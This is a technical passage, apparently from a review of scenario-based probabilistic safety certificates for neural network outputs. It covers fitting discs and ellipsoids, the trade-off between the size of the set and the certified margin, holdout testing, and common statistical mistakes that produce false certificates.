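2. The best centre lies on the line y₁ = 1. Moving it sideways at the same height takes it further from (0, 0) or (2, 0), which requires a larger radius and gains nothing. Call the centre (1, c).
3. The distance from the centre to either bottom corner is √(1 + c²), and the distance to the top corner is |1 − c|. When c is zero or more, the bottom corners are at least as far away, so the radius is √(1 + c²). A negative c makes the disc both larger and lower.
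4. The lowest point of the disc has height c − √(1 + c²), so the certified margin is 0.5 + c − √(1 + c²).

The disc is smallest at c = 0, where its radius is 1 and its margin is −0.5. Raising the centre makes the disc larger but also safer. Because the disc passes through both bottom corners, it dips below the line between them, towards the unsafe region, by √(1 + c²) − c. This depth decreases as c grows because a larger disc has a flatter edge between the corners.

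With the penalty r² = 1 + c², the optimisation maximises

0.5 + c − √(1 + c²) − λ(1 + c²).

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

1 − c/√(1 + c²) = 2λc.

For λ = 0.1, the solution is c ≈ 1.18, which gives a radius of about 1.55 and a margin of about 0.13. The certificate disappears when the margin reaches zero, which happens when 0.5 + c = √(1 + c²). Squaring both sides leaves 0.25 + c = 1, so c = 0.75 and the radius is 1.25. Putting these values into the derivative condition gives 1 − 0.6 = 1.5λ, so λ = 4/15. Any larger λ makes the margin negative.

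| λ | Height of centre | Radius | Area | Certified margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.84 | 3.01 | 28.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 7.5 | 0.13 |
| 4/15 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 3.5 | −0.22 |
| very large | 0 | 1 | 3.1 | −0.5 |

Half of the outputs lie on the horizontal axis, with a safety level of exactly 0.5, and none have less, so the true level r̄(ε) is 0.5 for every ε below one half. No disc certifies that level, because the outputs on the triangle's bottom edge are tied for least safe. At λ = 0.1, the disc certifies about a quarter of the true level and has more than seven times the triangle's area.

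Increasing the margin takes little extra area near the smallest disc but a great deal near the limit. Raising the centre from 0 to 0.1 adds 1 percent to the area and about 0.095 to the margin, but reaching a margin of 0.45 takes a disc with an area of 316, about a hundred times the smallest. If the smallest disc gives a slightly negative margin, an engineer may therefore be able to recover the certificate with a very small increase in size.

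Anderson and Sojoudi ran this example on sampled outputs with ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.1, and their disc certified the network.

### Three experiments with different results

The papers also report experiments that vary λ on three less artificial networks, always penalising r². The first network, from the 2020 preprint, is the small random ReLU network from the previous section, with its data-aligned ellipse.

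The second is a controller for ten linked subsystems, built from a graph neural network, which computes with the links of a graph. Links in the controller fail at random with probability 0.2. The output is the first two coordinates of the system's state after 20 time steps, and it is safe when the first coordinate is at least −0.05. The outputs were enclosed in discs, with ε = 0.05 and 581 samples. The third is a small network with tanh units and two inputs. Its outputs were also enclosed in discs, with ε = 0.1 and 291 samples.

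| Network | Values of λ | Certified margins | Margin lost at the largest λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ReLU network | 0, 0.0001, 1 | 42.7190, 42.7101, 42.4788 | 0.6% |
| Graph-network controller | 0, 1, 100 | 0.0058, 0.0054, −0.0061 | 205% |
| Tanh network | 0, 0.001, 1 | 0.423, 0.419, −1.107 | 362% |

The last column gives the loss as a share of the margin at λ = 0. The loss is trivial for the random network, but the other two networks lose their certificates. In absolute terms, the random network lost about 20 times as much margin as the controller (0.24 against 0.012). It kept its certificate because its outputs were so far from the boundary, whereas the controller started with a margin of only 0.0058.

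If the lowest sampled safety level is at least r‖a‖, where r is the radius of the smallest ball, every λ leads to a certificate. The centre of that ball is a weighted average of samples on its edge, so at least one sample is no safer than the centre. The ball's lowest safety level is r‖a‖ below the level at its centre, and therefore at most r‖a‖ below the lowest sampled level. A smaller λ never gives a larger drop. The triangle is the worst case because its least safe outputs are exactly as safe as the disc's centre, so the safety level drops by the full radius, from 0.5 to −0.5.

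The bound also shows why alignment helps. For an ellipsoid shaped by the covariance matrix Σ of the outputs, √(aᵀΣa), the standard deviation of the safety level, replaces ‖a‖, so the largest possible loss depends on how much the safety level itself varies. With a disc, it depends on the widest spread of the outputs in any direction, even one unrelated to safety. This may have been a problem for the tanh network, because its inputs filled a rectangle 15 times as long as it was wide, and the outputs of such a region may well form a long strip.

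Anderson and Sojoudi warned in the preprint that regularisation can turn a positive margin negative when the ball does not align with the data. The preprint's experiment was very unlikely to show this, because they chose its safety boundary at random and it happened to be very far away. The controller is the more useful test. Raising λ from 0 to a moderate 1 made its disc far smaller, achieving most of the localisation, and reduced the margin by only 0.0004.

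### Two safety constraints

Anderson and Sojoudi then added a second constraint to the controller, requiring the first coordinate to lie between −0.05 and 0. They fitted one disc for each boundary and took the intersection. They gave each disc half of ε and half of δ, which raised the requirement to 1,217 samples per disc, and drew a separate sample for each. If each disc misses at most ε/2 of the outputs, the intersection misses at most ε. Some samples can fall outside the intersection, since each disc only has to contain its own, but the guarantee still holds.

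λ = 0 and λ = 1 gave certificates, but λ = 100 did not. More surprisingly, although λ = 100 put the most emphasis on size, its intersection was in a sense looser than the one at λ = 1 and gave worse localisation. The tanh network behaved the same way.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the outputs fill a rectangle with corners (±1, ±0.2), with one safety boundary above it and one below. At λ = 10, both discs are the smallest disc around the rectangle, so their intersection is that same disc, with an area of 3.27. At λ = 0.1, the disc for the lower boundary moves up and the disc for the upper boundary moves down. Each disc grows to an area of 7.5, but their overlap is a lens with an area of only 1.89. The lens also stays farther from the safety boundaries, since it extends 0.57 above and below the middle of the rectangle, compared with 1.02 for the smallest disc.

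If λ gets too small, the lens grows again. As λ approaches zero, the discs become half-spaces and the lens widens into an infinite strip. In this example, the smallest lens has an area of about 1.4 and occurs at a λ of about 0.002. The penalty acts on each disc separately, but the engineer cares about their overlap, so the λ that gives the smallest discs need not give the smallest overlap.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

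The lens raises the question of whether a certificate has to give up any margin for a tighter set. With a single safety boundary, an engineer can fit a ball for localisation and a half-space for certification to the same samples, and then intersect them. The ball has a centre c and a radius r, and the half-space {y : s(y) ≥ t} has one parameter, the level t. The joint problem is to

maximise t − λr², subject to ‖y_j − c‖ ≤ r and s(y_j) ≥ t for every j.

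This problem is convex. The exact margin of the intersection is the larger of t and the ball's own margin. This maximum is generally not concave, so the problem maximises t instead, which is still a valid lower bound on the exact margin.

No constraint involves both t and the ball, so the problem splits into two, and the weight λ no longer affects the solution as long as it is positive. The solution consists of the lowest sampled safety level and the smallest ball containing the samples.

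In the triangle example, the half-space is everything on or above the horizontal axis, so its intersection with the smallest disc is the upper half of that disc:

| Set | Area | Certified margin |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest disc | 3.14 | −0.50 |
| Disc at λ = 0.1 | 7.53 | 0.13 |
| Smallest disc cut by the half-space | 1.57 | 0.50 |

The half-disc reaches the full true level and has half the area of the smallest disc, but it has one more parameter, so it needs more samples. In the plane, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the simple rule requires 621 samples instead of 581, and the binomial bound requires 366 instead of 324. Fitting the ball and the half-space separately, each with half of ε and δ and its own sample, would take 2,274 samples by the simple rule. The joint fit needs far fewer because a single theorem covers all four parameters.

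The trade-off in the experiments therefore comes from using one simple shape both to locate the outputs and to show that they are safe, not from a general conflict between those goals. A disc loses margin only where it extends past the least safe sample, and the half-space cuts off exactly that part. The same approach works for the controller with two boundaries. A disc and two half-spaces have five parameters and need 661 samples in total, compared with 2,434 for the two separate discs.

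However, the half-space does not always halve the area. If the unsafe region were to the left of the triangle, the disc would already touch the least safe output at (0, 0), so the disc would lose no margin and the half-space would cut off nothing. In high dimensions, the ball may describe the outputs poorly even after the cut, so a well-shaped ellipsoid is still useful.

A planning algorithm that accepts only balls or ellipsoids can't use a half-disc directly, so its users still have to weigh a small set against a large margin. The engineer also has to know the boundary before fitting, because the half-space must face it. The calculation shows what the optimisation would return, but Anderson and Sojoudi did not test this combination. Its value on trained networks will depend on how far the networks' smallest balls extend past the least safe outputs.

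### Certifying another property afterwards

An engineer may already have fitted a set when someone asks a further question about safety. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, show how to answer it from the same samples. Their method separates the property used in the design from the property that the user wants to certify:

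1. Fit the design to N samples, and find the smallest number of samples that would reproduce it on their own.
2. Among the remaining samples, count those that violate the additional property.
3. Add the two numbers to get k, and compute t from the equation below. With confidence 1 − δ, the additional property fails for a new sample with probability at most 1 − t.

(δ/N) Σ C(m, k) t^(m−k) = C(N, k) t^(N−k), with the sum running over m = k, …, N − 1.

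The proof enlarges the design by adding the count of violations to it. A new sample that violates the additional property raises the count, so it changes the enlarged design even when the original design stays the same. This satisfies the requirement in standard scenario theory that a new sample must change the solution if and only if the solution is unsuitable for that sample.

One of their examples is a controller for the sideways motion of an aircraft, designed from 2,000 random versions of the aircraft's dynamics. Four of these determined the design, which guaranteed a cost of at most 12.04 except with a probability of 1.53 percent. They then bounded the probability that the cost would exceed 80 percent of that figure. Of the samples, 71 failed the stricter test they used, so k was at most 75, and the bound was 6.94 percent with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁷.

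Another example is closer to fitting a small set and then asking whether it is safe. Carè and colleagues wanted to stabilise an inverted pendulum and keep its poles, the numbers that govern how quickly disturbances die out, inside a chosen region. Optimising the poles directly is hard, so they optimised the coefficients of a polynomial and checked the poles afterwards. Eight of the 2,000 samples determined the controller, and 191 others had poles outside the region. The resulting bound on the probability of missing the region was about 14 percent. Relaxing one of the requirements lowered the bound to about 2 percent, but the pendulum would then take roughly 75 percent longer to settle.

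By the same reasoning, an engineer can keep the smallest disc in the triangle example and still certify the network. Suppose the engineer fits the disc to 581 outputs, all of which are safe. Its margin is close to −0.5, so the disc gives no certificate on its own. With "the output is safe" as the additional property, there are no violations, and at most three samples determine the disc, so k is at most 3. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound on the probability that a new output is unsafe or outside the disc is just under 4 percent.

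This gives a yes-or-no result for each output, while the joint fit also gives a margin. To get a margin with this method, the engineer can choose several safety levels in advance and certify each one. Carè and colleagues did the equivalent for costs in a third example, using 100 thresholds with a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ each, for a total of 10⁻⁵. With 1,000 samples, this gave them upper and lower limits for the whole cost distribution. When they simulated 100,000 new cases, the observed distribution lay between the limits for both designs they tested.

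If engineers certify the set after fitting it, instead of adding a half-space to the fit, they don't need to know the boundary when they fit the set. A user who has not seen the samples can propose a new boundary a year later, and the old samples can still support a guarantee about it, as long as the noise has not changed. The analysis can also continue if a sample is unsafe, although each unsafe sample adds one to k and weakens the bound. By contrast, if a set must contain every sample, one unsafe sample makes its margin negative.

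### Choosing λ

Anderson and Sojoudi leave open how best to choose λ. An engineer can avoid this problem when only the certificate or only localisation matters, or when the user can accept the intersection from the joint fit.

When a single ball or ellipsoid has to serve both purposes, a λ borrowed from another problem is meaningless, because its effect depends on the units. If the engineer in the triangle example switches from metres to centimetres, margins become 100 times as large and r² becomes 10,000 times as large, so λ has to fall from 0.1 to 0.001 to give the same disc. The λ = 100 in the controller experiment and the λ = 1 in the tanh experiment therefore can't be compared directly. A λ suited to a penalty on r² also will not suit one on r or the volume. Pantazis and Chong likewise say that their ρ should match both the shape of the sets and the measure of size.

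It is often easier to choose a margin than an exchange rate. The engineer can fix a required margin m in advance and look for the smallest ball that contains the samples and has a margin of at least m:

minimise r², subject to b + aᵀc − r‖a‖ ≥ m and ‖y_j − c‖ ≤ r for every j.

This problem is also convex and has the same number of parameters. For the triangle with m = 0, it returns the disc with centre (1, 0.75) and radius 1.25. This is the solution for λ = 4/15, but finding it this way doesn't require knowing that value. If no ball meets the requirement, the engineer issues no certificate. A requirement slightly above zero leaves some room for numerical error in the solver.

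An engineer who prefers to set λ directly can use a pilot batch of separate samples drawn only for this purpose. They can try as many values as they like on the pilot batch, plot the margin against the size of the set, and look for the point where shrinking the set further starts to reduce the margin sharply. They then fix λ, draw a new sample of the full size and fit the set once. For the controller, an engineer using such a plot would probably have chosen a value near 1 rather than 100. The new sample may contain a less safe output than any in the pilot batch, so a value that only just certifies the pilot batch is a poor choice.

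Choosing the best of several values on the final sample requires a correction to the guarantee, which the next section explains. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025), which predicts how long optimisation algorithms take, criticises an earlier method because its confidence falls linearly with the number of candidate values it evaluates. The paper instead sets its penalty weight from a target number of violations chosen without looking at the samples.

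## How a fitted set comes to cover too little

The coverage theorem requires the engineer to fix a convex problem before sampling, draw enough samples, draw them independently, and draw them from the same noise that will affect the network in use. At δ = 10⁻⁵, a false certificate almost always means that one of these four conditions failed. The failure is rarely visible in the fitted set, so a reviewer has to check how the engineer produced it.

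### Too few samples

Suppose an engineer fits the smallest disc around 50 outputs and claims that it covers at least 95 percent of future outputs. A disc has three parameters, so the binomial bound has three terms, for zero, one and two heads in 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads 5 percent of the time:

The probability that the fitted set's coverage is below 0.95 is at most 0.95⁵⁰ + 50 · 0.05 · 0.95⁴⁹ + 1,225 · 0.05² · 0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 0.077 + 0.202 + 0.261 = 0.54.

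The claim may therefore be more likely false than true. The bound of Campi and Garatti is exact for fully supported problems, which always have p support constraints. The smallest disc sometimes has only two support constraints, so 54 percent is an upper limit on the chance of failure. If the outputs are spread continuously along a line, two points always determine the disc, so the third term drops out and the chance of failure is exactly 28 percent.

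If the disc grows noticeably when the engineer adds a second batch, that is a sign of too few samples. Drawing more lowers the bound to 12 percent with 100 samples, 0.23 percent with 200, and below 0.001 percent with 324. An engineer who can't draw more can claim lower coverage, such as about 71 percent with 50 samples at δ = 10⁻⁵.

### A shape fitted to the samples it encloses

In their 2020 preprint, Anderson and Sojoudi computed the ellipse's shape matrix Q from the same 291 outputs that the ellipse then had to contain. That sample size assumes p = 3, which counts the centre and the radius but not the three numbers in Q.

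The theorem does not cover this procedure, because its proof relies on most samples having no effect on the solution. With a fixed Q, the engineer can delete any sample well inside the ellipse and get the same ellipse. If Q is computed from the samples, deleting almost any of them changes Q and therefore the ellipse. Nearly every sample then supports the solution, so the limit of three support constraints no longer applies.

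A sample far from the others also stretches the covariance in its own direction, which makes it look less extreme, whereas a new output has no effect on the covariance. In the worst case, such as ten samples of a ten-dimensional output, the samples lie in a flat, nine-dimensional slice of the space. Their covariance then describes an ellipsoid with no thickness, which can contain all ten samples and still miss every future output.

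This is not evidence that the ellipse in the preprint covered too little. With 291 samples in two dimensions, deleting one hardly changes the covariance, so the effect was probably small. But the stated confidence of 0.99999 is unproven. Raising p from 3 to 5, the number of parameters of a general ellipse, would not prove it, because that count applies when a single convex problem chooses the shape and the centre together. A standard bound based on VC dimension holds for every ellipse at once, however it was chosen, but it requires about 1,400 samples.

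A separate batch is much cheaper:

1. Draw, say, 100 outputs and compute Q from them.
2. Set those outputs aside.
3. Draw 291 new outputs and fit the centre and radius to them.

Once the first batch is fixed, Q is a constant, so the theorem applies to the new samples with p = 3. This holds for every value Q could have taken, so the overall confidence is also at least 1 − δ.

In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate where a dynamical system will go. They use 100 trajectories to fit a model and the proportions of their sets, then another 100 to determine the overall size. In a test where one component of the noise was 20 times as large as the others, leaving out the step of fitting the proportions made the final set 554 times as large.

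### Choosing after looking

An engineer who tries λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on the same samples and keeps the best disc has let the samples choose λ. The theorem covers each disc separately, but the chance that at least one of the three covers too little can be as high as 3δ. The repair is to give each value a third of δ. All three discs are then ε-covers with confidence 1 − δ, so the engineer may keep whichever looks best. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the simple rule becomes

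N ≥ 40 × (ln 300,000 + 3) = 624.5,

so 625 samples instead of 581. The cost rises only with the logarithm of the number of values, but the engineer has to list them before sampling. If the engineer keeps adjusting λ until the picture looks right, there is no list to count. The guarantee then has to hold for every disc at once, or the engineer has to fix the final λ and draw fresh samples.

| What the engineer may choose after seeing the samples | Samples needed |
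|---|---|
| Nothing | 581 |
| One of three listed values of λ | 625 |
| One of 100 listed values of λ | 765 |
| Any disc that contains all the samples | about 2,140 |

The last row again uses the VC bound, which is loose, so the true requirement may be lower.

One kind of unlimited search needs no extra samples because the engineer decides in advance to look for the largest λ that still gives a certificate. The result is the smallest disc with a margin of at least zero. That disc is the solution to the single convex problem with three parameters in the previous section, so 581 samples are enough.

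The same correction applies to choosing the family of sets. An engineer who plans to try discs, boxes and ellipses can assign a third of δ to each family and use that family's p.

Choosing the tolerance ε after looking at the samples is harder to spot. Suppose the engineer fits a disc to 581 samples, sees that only two of them determine it, and puts p = 2 into the binomial bound. This gives ε ≈ 0.024, compared with 0.028 for p = 3. But the number of supporting samples is random, and the bound does not account for that. Carè and colleagues use an equation that does, and it gives about 0.034 for two supporting samples and no violations. The engineer would have done better to keep p = 3. Dietrich and colleagues point out a related mistake in published work on conformal prediction, which the next section discusses.

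Repeating a test until it passes is another way of choosing samples. Suppose an engineer tests a network with 50 samples and a half-space of fixed direction, and draws a new batch whenever the certificate fails. If the network is unsafe slightly more than 5 percent of the time, each attempt has a chance of almost 7.7 percent of producing a false certificate at ε = 0.05. Over ten attempts, the chance rises to about 55 percent. To keep the total chance of a false certificate to at most δ over k planned attempts, the engineer should allow each attempt at most δ/k. Retraining the network after a failure and testing it on the same noise samples causes a similar problem, because the network then depends on those samples.

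### Trimming outliers

A few extreme outputs can make a set much larger, but deleting them and refitting raises the chance that the set covers too little. For example, a half-space of fixed direction needs 225 samples at ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If an engineer deletes the five least safe samples and moves the boundary to the sixth, the half-space covers too little whenever five or fewer of the 225 samples fall in the least safe 5 percent of the output distribution. The probability of this is 2.9 percent, nearly 3,000 times the stated δ.

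An engineer who plans to delete five samples can compensate by drawing 442 instead of 225. The increase must be larger for discs and other sets, because the engineer also chooses which samples to delete. The next section gives the general rule, and *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020) proves a tighter rule for fully supported problems when a preset scheme removes the samples.

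An intersection of two discs can validly leave out some samples, so a plot that shows samples outside the set does not prove an error. Deletions that readers cannot trace are more worrying, as when a paper reports 581 samples "after cleaning" but not how many there were before. Some deletions are legitimate, such as removing runs in which the simulator crashed. The certificate then applies only to runs that do not crash, and it should include that condition.

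### Several safety constraints

Suppose an output is safe when it lies in a strip, and the engineer fits one half-space for each edge, both with ε = 0.05. Each half-space may miss 5 percent of outputs. If one misses 5 percent at the top and the other misses 5 percent at the bottom, their intersection misses 10 percent, so the combined claim of 95 percent is false even though each certificate is true. For a digit classifier with nine rivals, nine separate certificates at ε = 0.05 together guarantee only 55 percent. A warning sign is a single ε reported for a list of constraints, with no statement of whether it applies to each constraint or to all of them together.

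Dividing both ε and δ by the number of constraints, n, fixes the problem. Anderson and Sojoudi note that the number of samples per constraint then grows roughly as n·ln n. They draw a separate set of samples for each constraint, so their total grows as n²·ln n. When the safe region has many sides, they suggest certifying a simpler region inside it.

The separate samples are unnecessary, however. The probability that at least one set fails is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, even if all the sets come from the same samples. For the nine rivals, 2,461 shared samples therefore give the same guarantee as nine separate batches with a total of 22,149. (Taking the minimum over all nine margins, as described earlier, is cheaper still.)

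The chance that at least one bound is wrong grows with the number of bounds in a table of results. The main comparison with PROVEN used four networks, five noise radii, three values of ε and ten images, which makes 600 sampled bounds. With δ = 10⁻⁵ for each bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 0.6 percent. With δ = 0.01, the expected number of wrong bounds could be as high as six.

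### Samples that depend on one another

The binomial bound counts every sample as a separate chance to find an output that the set misses, but dependent samples provide fewer separate chances. Suppose a sensor's error stays constant for ten readings at a time, and an engineer records 580 readings in a row. These readings contain only 58 independent outputs. For a disc and ε = 0.05, the bound on the chance of covering too little is 44 percent with 58 independent samples, compared with less than one in a billion with 580.

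Plotting the outputs in the order they arrived often reveals this problem, because neighbouring points lie close together. Selective sampling also breaks the assumption. Anderson and Sojoudi point out that an engineer can't concentrate samples on inputs that seem informative, even though this might look more efficient.

For time-series data, the engineer can count a whole trajectory as one sample. Pantazis and Chong define their probability distribution over complete trajectories, so states within a trajectory may depend on one another as long as the trajectories are independent. Huang and colleagues reduce each trajectory to its largest prediction error, scaled by the typical error at that time step. If a new trajectory's largest scaled error is below the threshold, the whole trajectory stays inside the estimated sets. For 95 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence, they need at least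 59 trajectories, however long each one is.

The test used 100 calibration trajectories of 50 steps each. In 3.5 percent of 1,000 repetitions, fewer than 95 percent of new trajectories were below the threshold. The permitted rate of such failures was 5 percent. Each trajectory counts as only one sample, so a long recording of a single run helps very little.

### Noise that differs from the noise in use

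Even a perfect sample supports a guarantee only about the distribution it came from. Huang and colleagues measured how much this matters on a five-dimensional linear system. They sized their sets for 95 percent coverage under one distribution of starting states and inputs, then tested them on 10,000 trajectories from that distribution and from three others. One version of the sets used errors in predicting the states. Two simpler versions used the states' positions, one relative to the region the model predicts and the other relative to the average training state.

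| Test conditions | Prediction errors | Position relative to predicted region | Position relative to average state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in calibration | 100.00% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| New starting states | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| New controller | 100.00% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Both changed | 100.00% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

Under the original conditions, an engineer would probably prefer the simpler sets, because they exceeded the target with about a sixth of the volume of the sets based on prediction errors. When the starting states and the inputs both moved to extremes, most trajectories left at least one of the simpler sets. The prediction errors changed little because they depend on the starting state and the controller only through inaccuracies in the model. A formal guarantee for a new controller requires a bound on those inaccuracies and a correspondingly larger set. The random noise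 had the same distribution in all four tests, so the experiment does not show that the method still works when that distribution changes.

If the engineer can list the possible noise distributions, Anderson and Sojoudi offer a simple repair. Suppose a camera has to work in four kinds of weather, each with its own noise:

1. Give each distribution a quarter of δ, but keep the full ε.
2. Draw a separate sample from each distribution and fit a set to it. With discs, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵, each sample needs 636 outputs.
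3. Take the union of the four sets. Its certified margin is the lowest of the four margins.

The engineer doesn't have to divide ε among the sets, because the set fitted to the true distribution covers enough on its own and the union only adds outputs. With several safety constraints, the engineer takes an intersection instead, which can lose outputs from every set. The union's guarantee doesn't extend to a fifth kind of weather, but it holds if the weather changes at random among the four, since the union covers at least 1 − ε of the outputs in each.

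When no one can list the possible distributions, recent methods assume a limit on how far the noise has shifted. They use different measures of the shift. One is the total variation distance ρ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Landing inside the fitted set is one such event, so coverage can fall by at most ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this for conformal guarantees, including those that hold with confidence 1 − δ. If ρ is 0.02, an engineer who needs ε = 0.05 can fit the disc with ε = 0.03, which takes 968 samples. If ρ is 0.05 or more, this correction can't give a guarantee at ε = 0.05, however many samples the engineer draws.

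Total variation distance can be large for shifts that look harmless. For example, if an image has 784 pixels, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, brightening every pixel by 0.01 puts a total variation distance of about 0.84 between the old and new inputs. A bound based on that distance would be useless, even though the network's outputs may have moved very little.

Wasserstein distances instead measure how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) considers shifts in which no value moves by more than η and restores the guarantee by adding η to the threshold. For a disc, if no output moves by more than η, the engineer can add η to the radius, which lowers the certified margin by η‖a‖. In the triangle example, the disc for λ = 0.1 has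 a margin of about 0.13, so its certificate still holds if the outputs move by up to about 0.13. An engineer who knows only how far the inputs may shift also needs a limit on how much the network can amplify that shift.

Pantazis and Chong limit only the average movement, μ. They fit sets that contain each sampled trajectory even after a perturbation of up to R, except for trajectories that their penalty allows to stray. A shifted trajectory can leave the sets only if a perturbation of up to R could already push the original out, or if the shift moved it by more than R. The probability of moving more than R is at most μ/R, so the bound on the chance of leaving the sets rises by μ/R.

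One test of the bound used 1,000 trajectories for fitting and 3,000 from a slightly different distribution, for which μ was at most 0.0243. The share of trajectories that left the sets stayed below the bound for balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes (symmetric, flat-sided sets). This is weak evidence that the bound is useful, because the share would also stay below a loose bound. To keep the extra term at 5 percent, R has to be 20 times μ, or about 0.49 in this test, and the sets have to grow to allow for it.

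*When Environments Shift* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to safe planning, gives a correction based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. This metric lets a small share of the probability move anywhere and the rest move only a short way, so it suits noise that usually changes slightly and rarely changes drastically.

All of these corrections need an estimate of the shift's size, which the original samples can't provide. An engineer who guesses too low gets a false certificate, just as if they had ignored the shift. If samples of the deployment noise are available, it is usually safer to fit the set to them or use them as a holdout set.

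## Measuring coverage and resizing the set

An engineer who has adjusted λ by eye, or shaped an ellipse to the samples it encloses, can no longer rely on a theorem about the fit. The set may still cover enough of the outputs, and fresh outputs can show whether it does. They can also show that the set is larger or smaller than necessary, in which case the engineer may want to resize it.

### The holdout test

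The simplest method treats the finished set as fixed:

1. Fit the set in any way at all, using one batch of samples.
2. Draw M fresh outputs and count the number k that fall outside the set.
3. Find the largest miss probability e that is still compatible with so few misses:

ε = max { e : Σ C(M, i) eⁱ (1 − e)^(M−i) ≥ δ }, with the sum running over i = 0, …, k.

The sum is the probability of k or fewer misses in M draws when each draw misses with probability e. It falls as e rises, so bisection can find ε, a step called binomial tail inversion. The set is an ε-cover with confidence 1 − δ.

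The test works however the engineer chose the set, because the set is fixed before the fresh outputs are drawn. The set doesn't have to be convex, and its number of parameters doesn't matter. Dietrich and colleagues (2025) point out that the test applies even to sets produced by a neural network. The bound is also almost exact, since for a given set it fails in a proportion of repetitions very close to δ.

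At ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a holdout test needs 225 fresh outputs if none miss, or 442 if up to five miss. A half-space with a fixed direction needs the same sample sizes when the engineer discards zero or five samples, respectively, because the same binomial sum governs both problems. The VC bound in the previous section required about 2,140 samples for a disc adjusted freely after looking at the samples. With a holdout test, the engineer can adjust the disc freely on one batch and then needs only a few hundred fresh outputs to test it.

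The engineer doesn't have to choose the permitted number of misses in advance. A test of 442 outputs gives ε = 0.026 if there are no misses and ε = 0.05 if there are five, and the claim is valid in either case. With no misses, ε is at most ln(1/δ)/M, so doubling the number of test outputs, M, halves this bound. With some misses, ε approaches the true miss rate from above as M grows, and the gap shrinks only as 1/√M.

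### Dividing a fixed number of samples

If a simulator can produce more outputs cheaply, the engineer can make both batches large. Otherwise, every sample used for testing is one fewer for fitting. Dietrich and colleagues divided 3,000 simulations of the Duffing oscillator in nine ways, with δ = 10⁻⁹. They fitted a non-convex set built from two bell-shaped functions. These are seven of the nine results, including the two mentioned in the first section:

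| Samples for fitting | Samples for testing | Size of set | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 0.57 | 0.776 |
| 100 | 2,900 | 1.44 | 0.089 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.64 | 0.024 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.54 | 0.018 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1.56 | 0.024 |
| 2,900 | 100 | 1.55 | 0.214 |
| 2,990 | 10 | 1.53 | 0.874 |

The top and bottom rows both have a very high ε, but for different reasons. The set in the top row was fitted to only ten samples and is too small. With 2,990 tests the bound lies close to the observed miss rate, so an ε of 0.776 means that roughly 73 percent of the test outcomes fell outside the set. The set in the bottom row is almost the same size as the one from the even split and is probably just as good, but ten tests are too few to show this. Even if none of them miss, ε is 1 − (10⁻⁹)^(1/10) = 0.874. An engineer should refit the set in the top row, but only needs to draw more test samples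 for the one in the bottom row.

The best split between fitting and testing samples depends on the problem. For a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, 1,000 for fitting and 2,000 for testing gave the lowest ε, 0.019, while the even split gave 0.026. Picking the best of nine splits after seeing the results multiplies δ by nine, which is harmless when δ is 10⁻⁹.

More testing can't bring ε below the set's true miss rate. In another experiment, Dietrich and colleagues fitted a tube around the path of a linear system over time, using 1,500 trajectories, and tested it on 1,500 more. Of these, 138 (9.2 percent) left the tube at some point, and ε was 0.144. A much larger test would have lowered ε to about 0.09 at best, so anyone who needs 95 percent coverage would have to widen the tube.

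### Counting the samples that determine the set

When each sample requires a physical experiment, the engineer may want to use all of them for fitting. A method called "wait and judge" makes this possible even for non-convex families. It counts the samples that determined the solution and treats the others as evidence that the set covers new outputs:

1. Fit the set to all N samples.
2. Remove one sample and refit. If the set stays the same, leave that sample out for good, and otherwise put it back. Do this for every sample in turn.
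3. Let k be the number of samples that remain. Put this k, with no violations added, into the equation that Carè and colleagues use to certify a further property, solve it for t, and set ε = 1 − t.

The complexity of the solution is the smallest number k of samples that reproduces the set. Finding this number can be very hard, but ε rises with k, so any list of samples that reproduces the set gives a valid bound.

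The theorem doesn't need convexity, because the engineer observes k instead of deriving a limit on it from the number of parameters. The striped sets from an earlier section show how counting k prevents a false certificate. Suppose the engineer looks for the smallest θ that puts every sample inside a stripe. Each sample rules out about 95 percent of the candidate values, so removing almost any sample would allow a smaller θ. That makes k about 95 percent of N, and the resulting bound on coverage is too weak to certify the set.

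Dietrich and colleagues compared this method with the holdout test on the same total of 3,000 samples:

| System | Method | ε | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | Holdout, best split | 0.018 | 10–15 seconds |
| Duffing oscillator | Wait and judge | 0.035 | 22 minutes |
| Quadrotor | Holdout, best split | 0.019 | 35–50 seconds |
| Quadrotor | Wait and judge | 0.051 | 5.5 hours |

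The sets were almost the same size under both methods, so the holdout test gave a stronger guarantee with almost no loss of tightness. The test doesn't guarantee that the set contains every sample, since some test outputs may fall outside it.

Refitting the set once for every sample takes most of the running time. This is rarely necessary for convex problems, because the samples on the edge of the set usually determine the solution. In a non-convex problem, samples well inside the set can also affect it.

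A shortcut can replace counting by removal in non-convex problems where each constraint compares a function of the decision with a number that depends only on the sample. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* tests it on the problem of choosing which power plants to switch on, given past records of demand. Counting by removal took 4 hours and 33 minutes on average, while the shortcut took half a millisecond and gave bounds that were the same or slightly weaker.

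If a set has flat sides facing fixed directions, each side only has to reach the farthest sample in its direction. A box in ten dimensions has 20 sides, so at most 20 samples determine how far they must reach. This holds even if the engineer minimises a non-convex quantity, such as the box's volume.

### Discarding a planned number of samples

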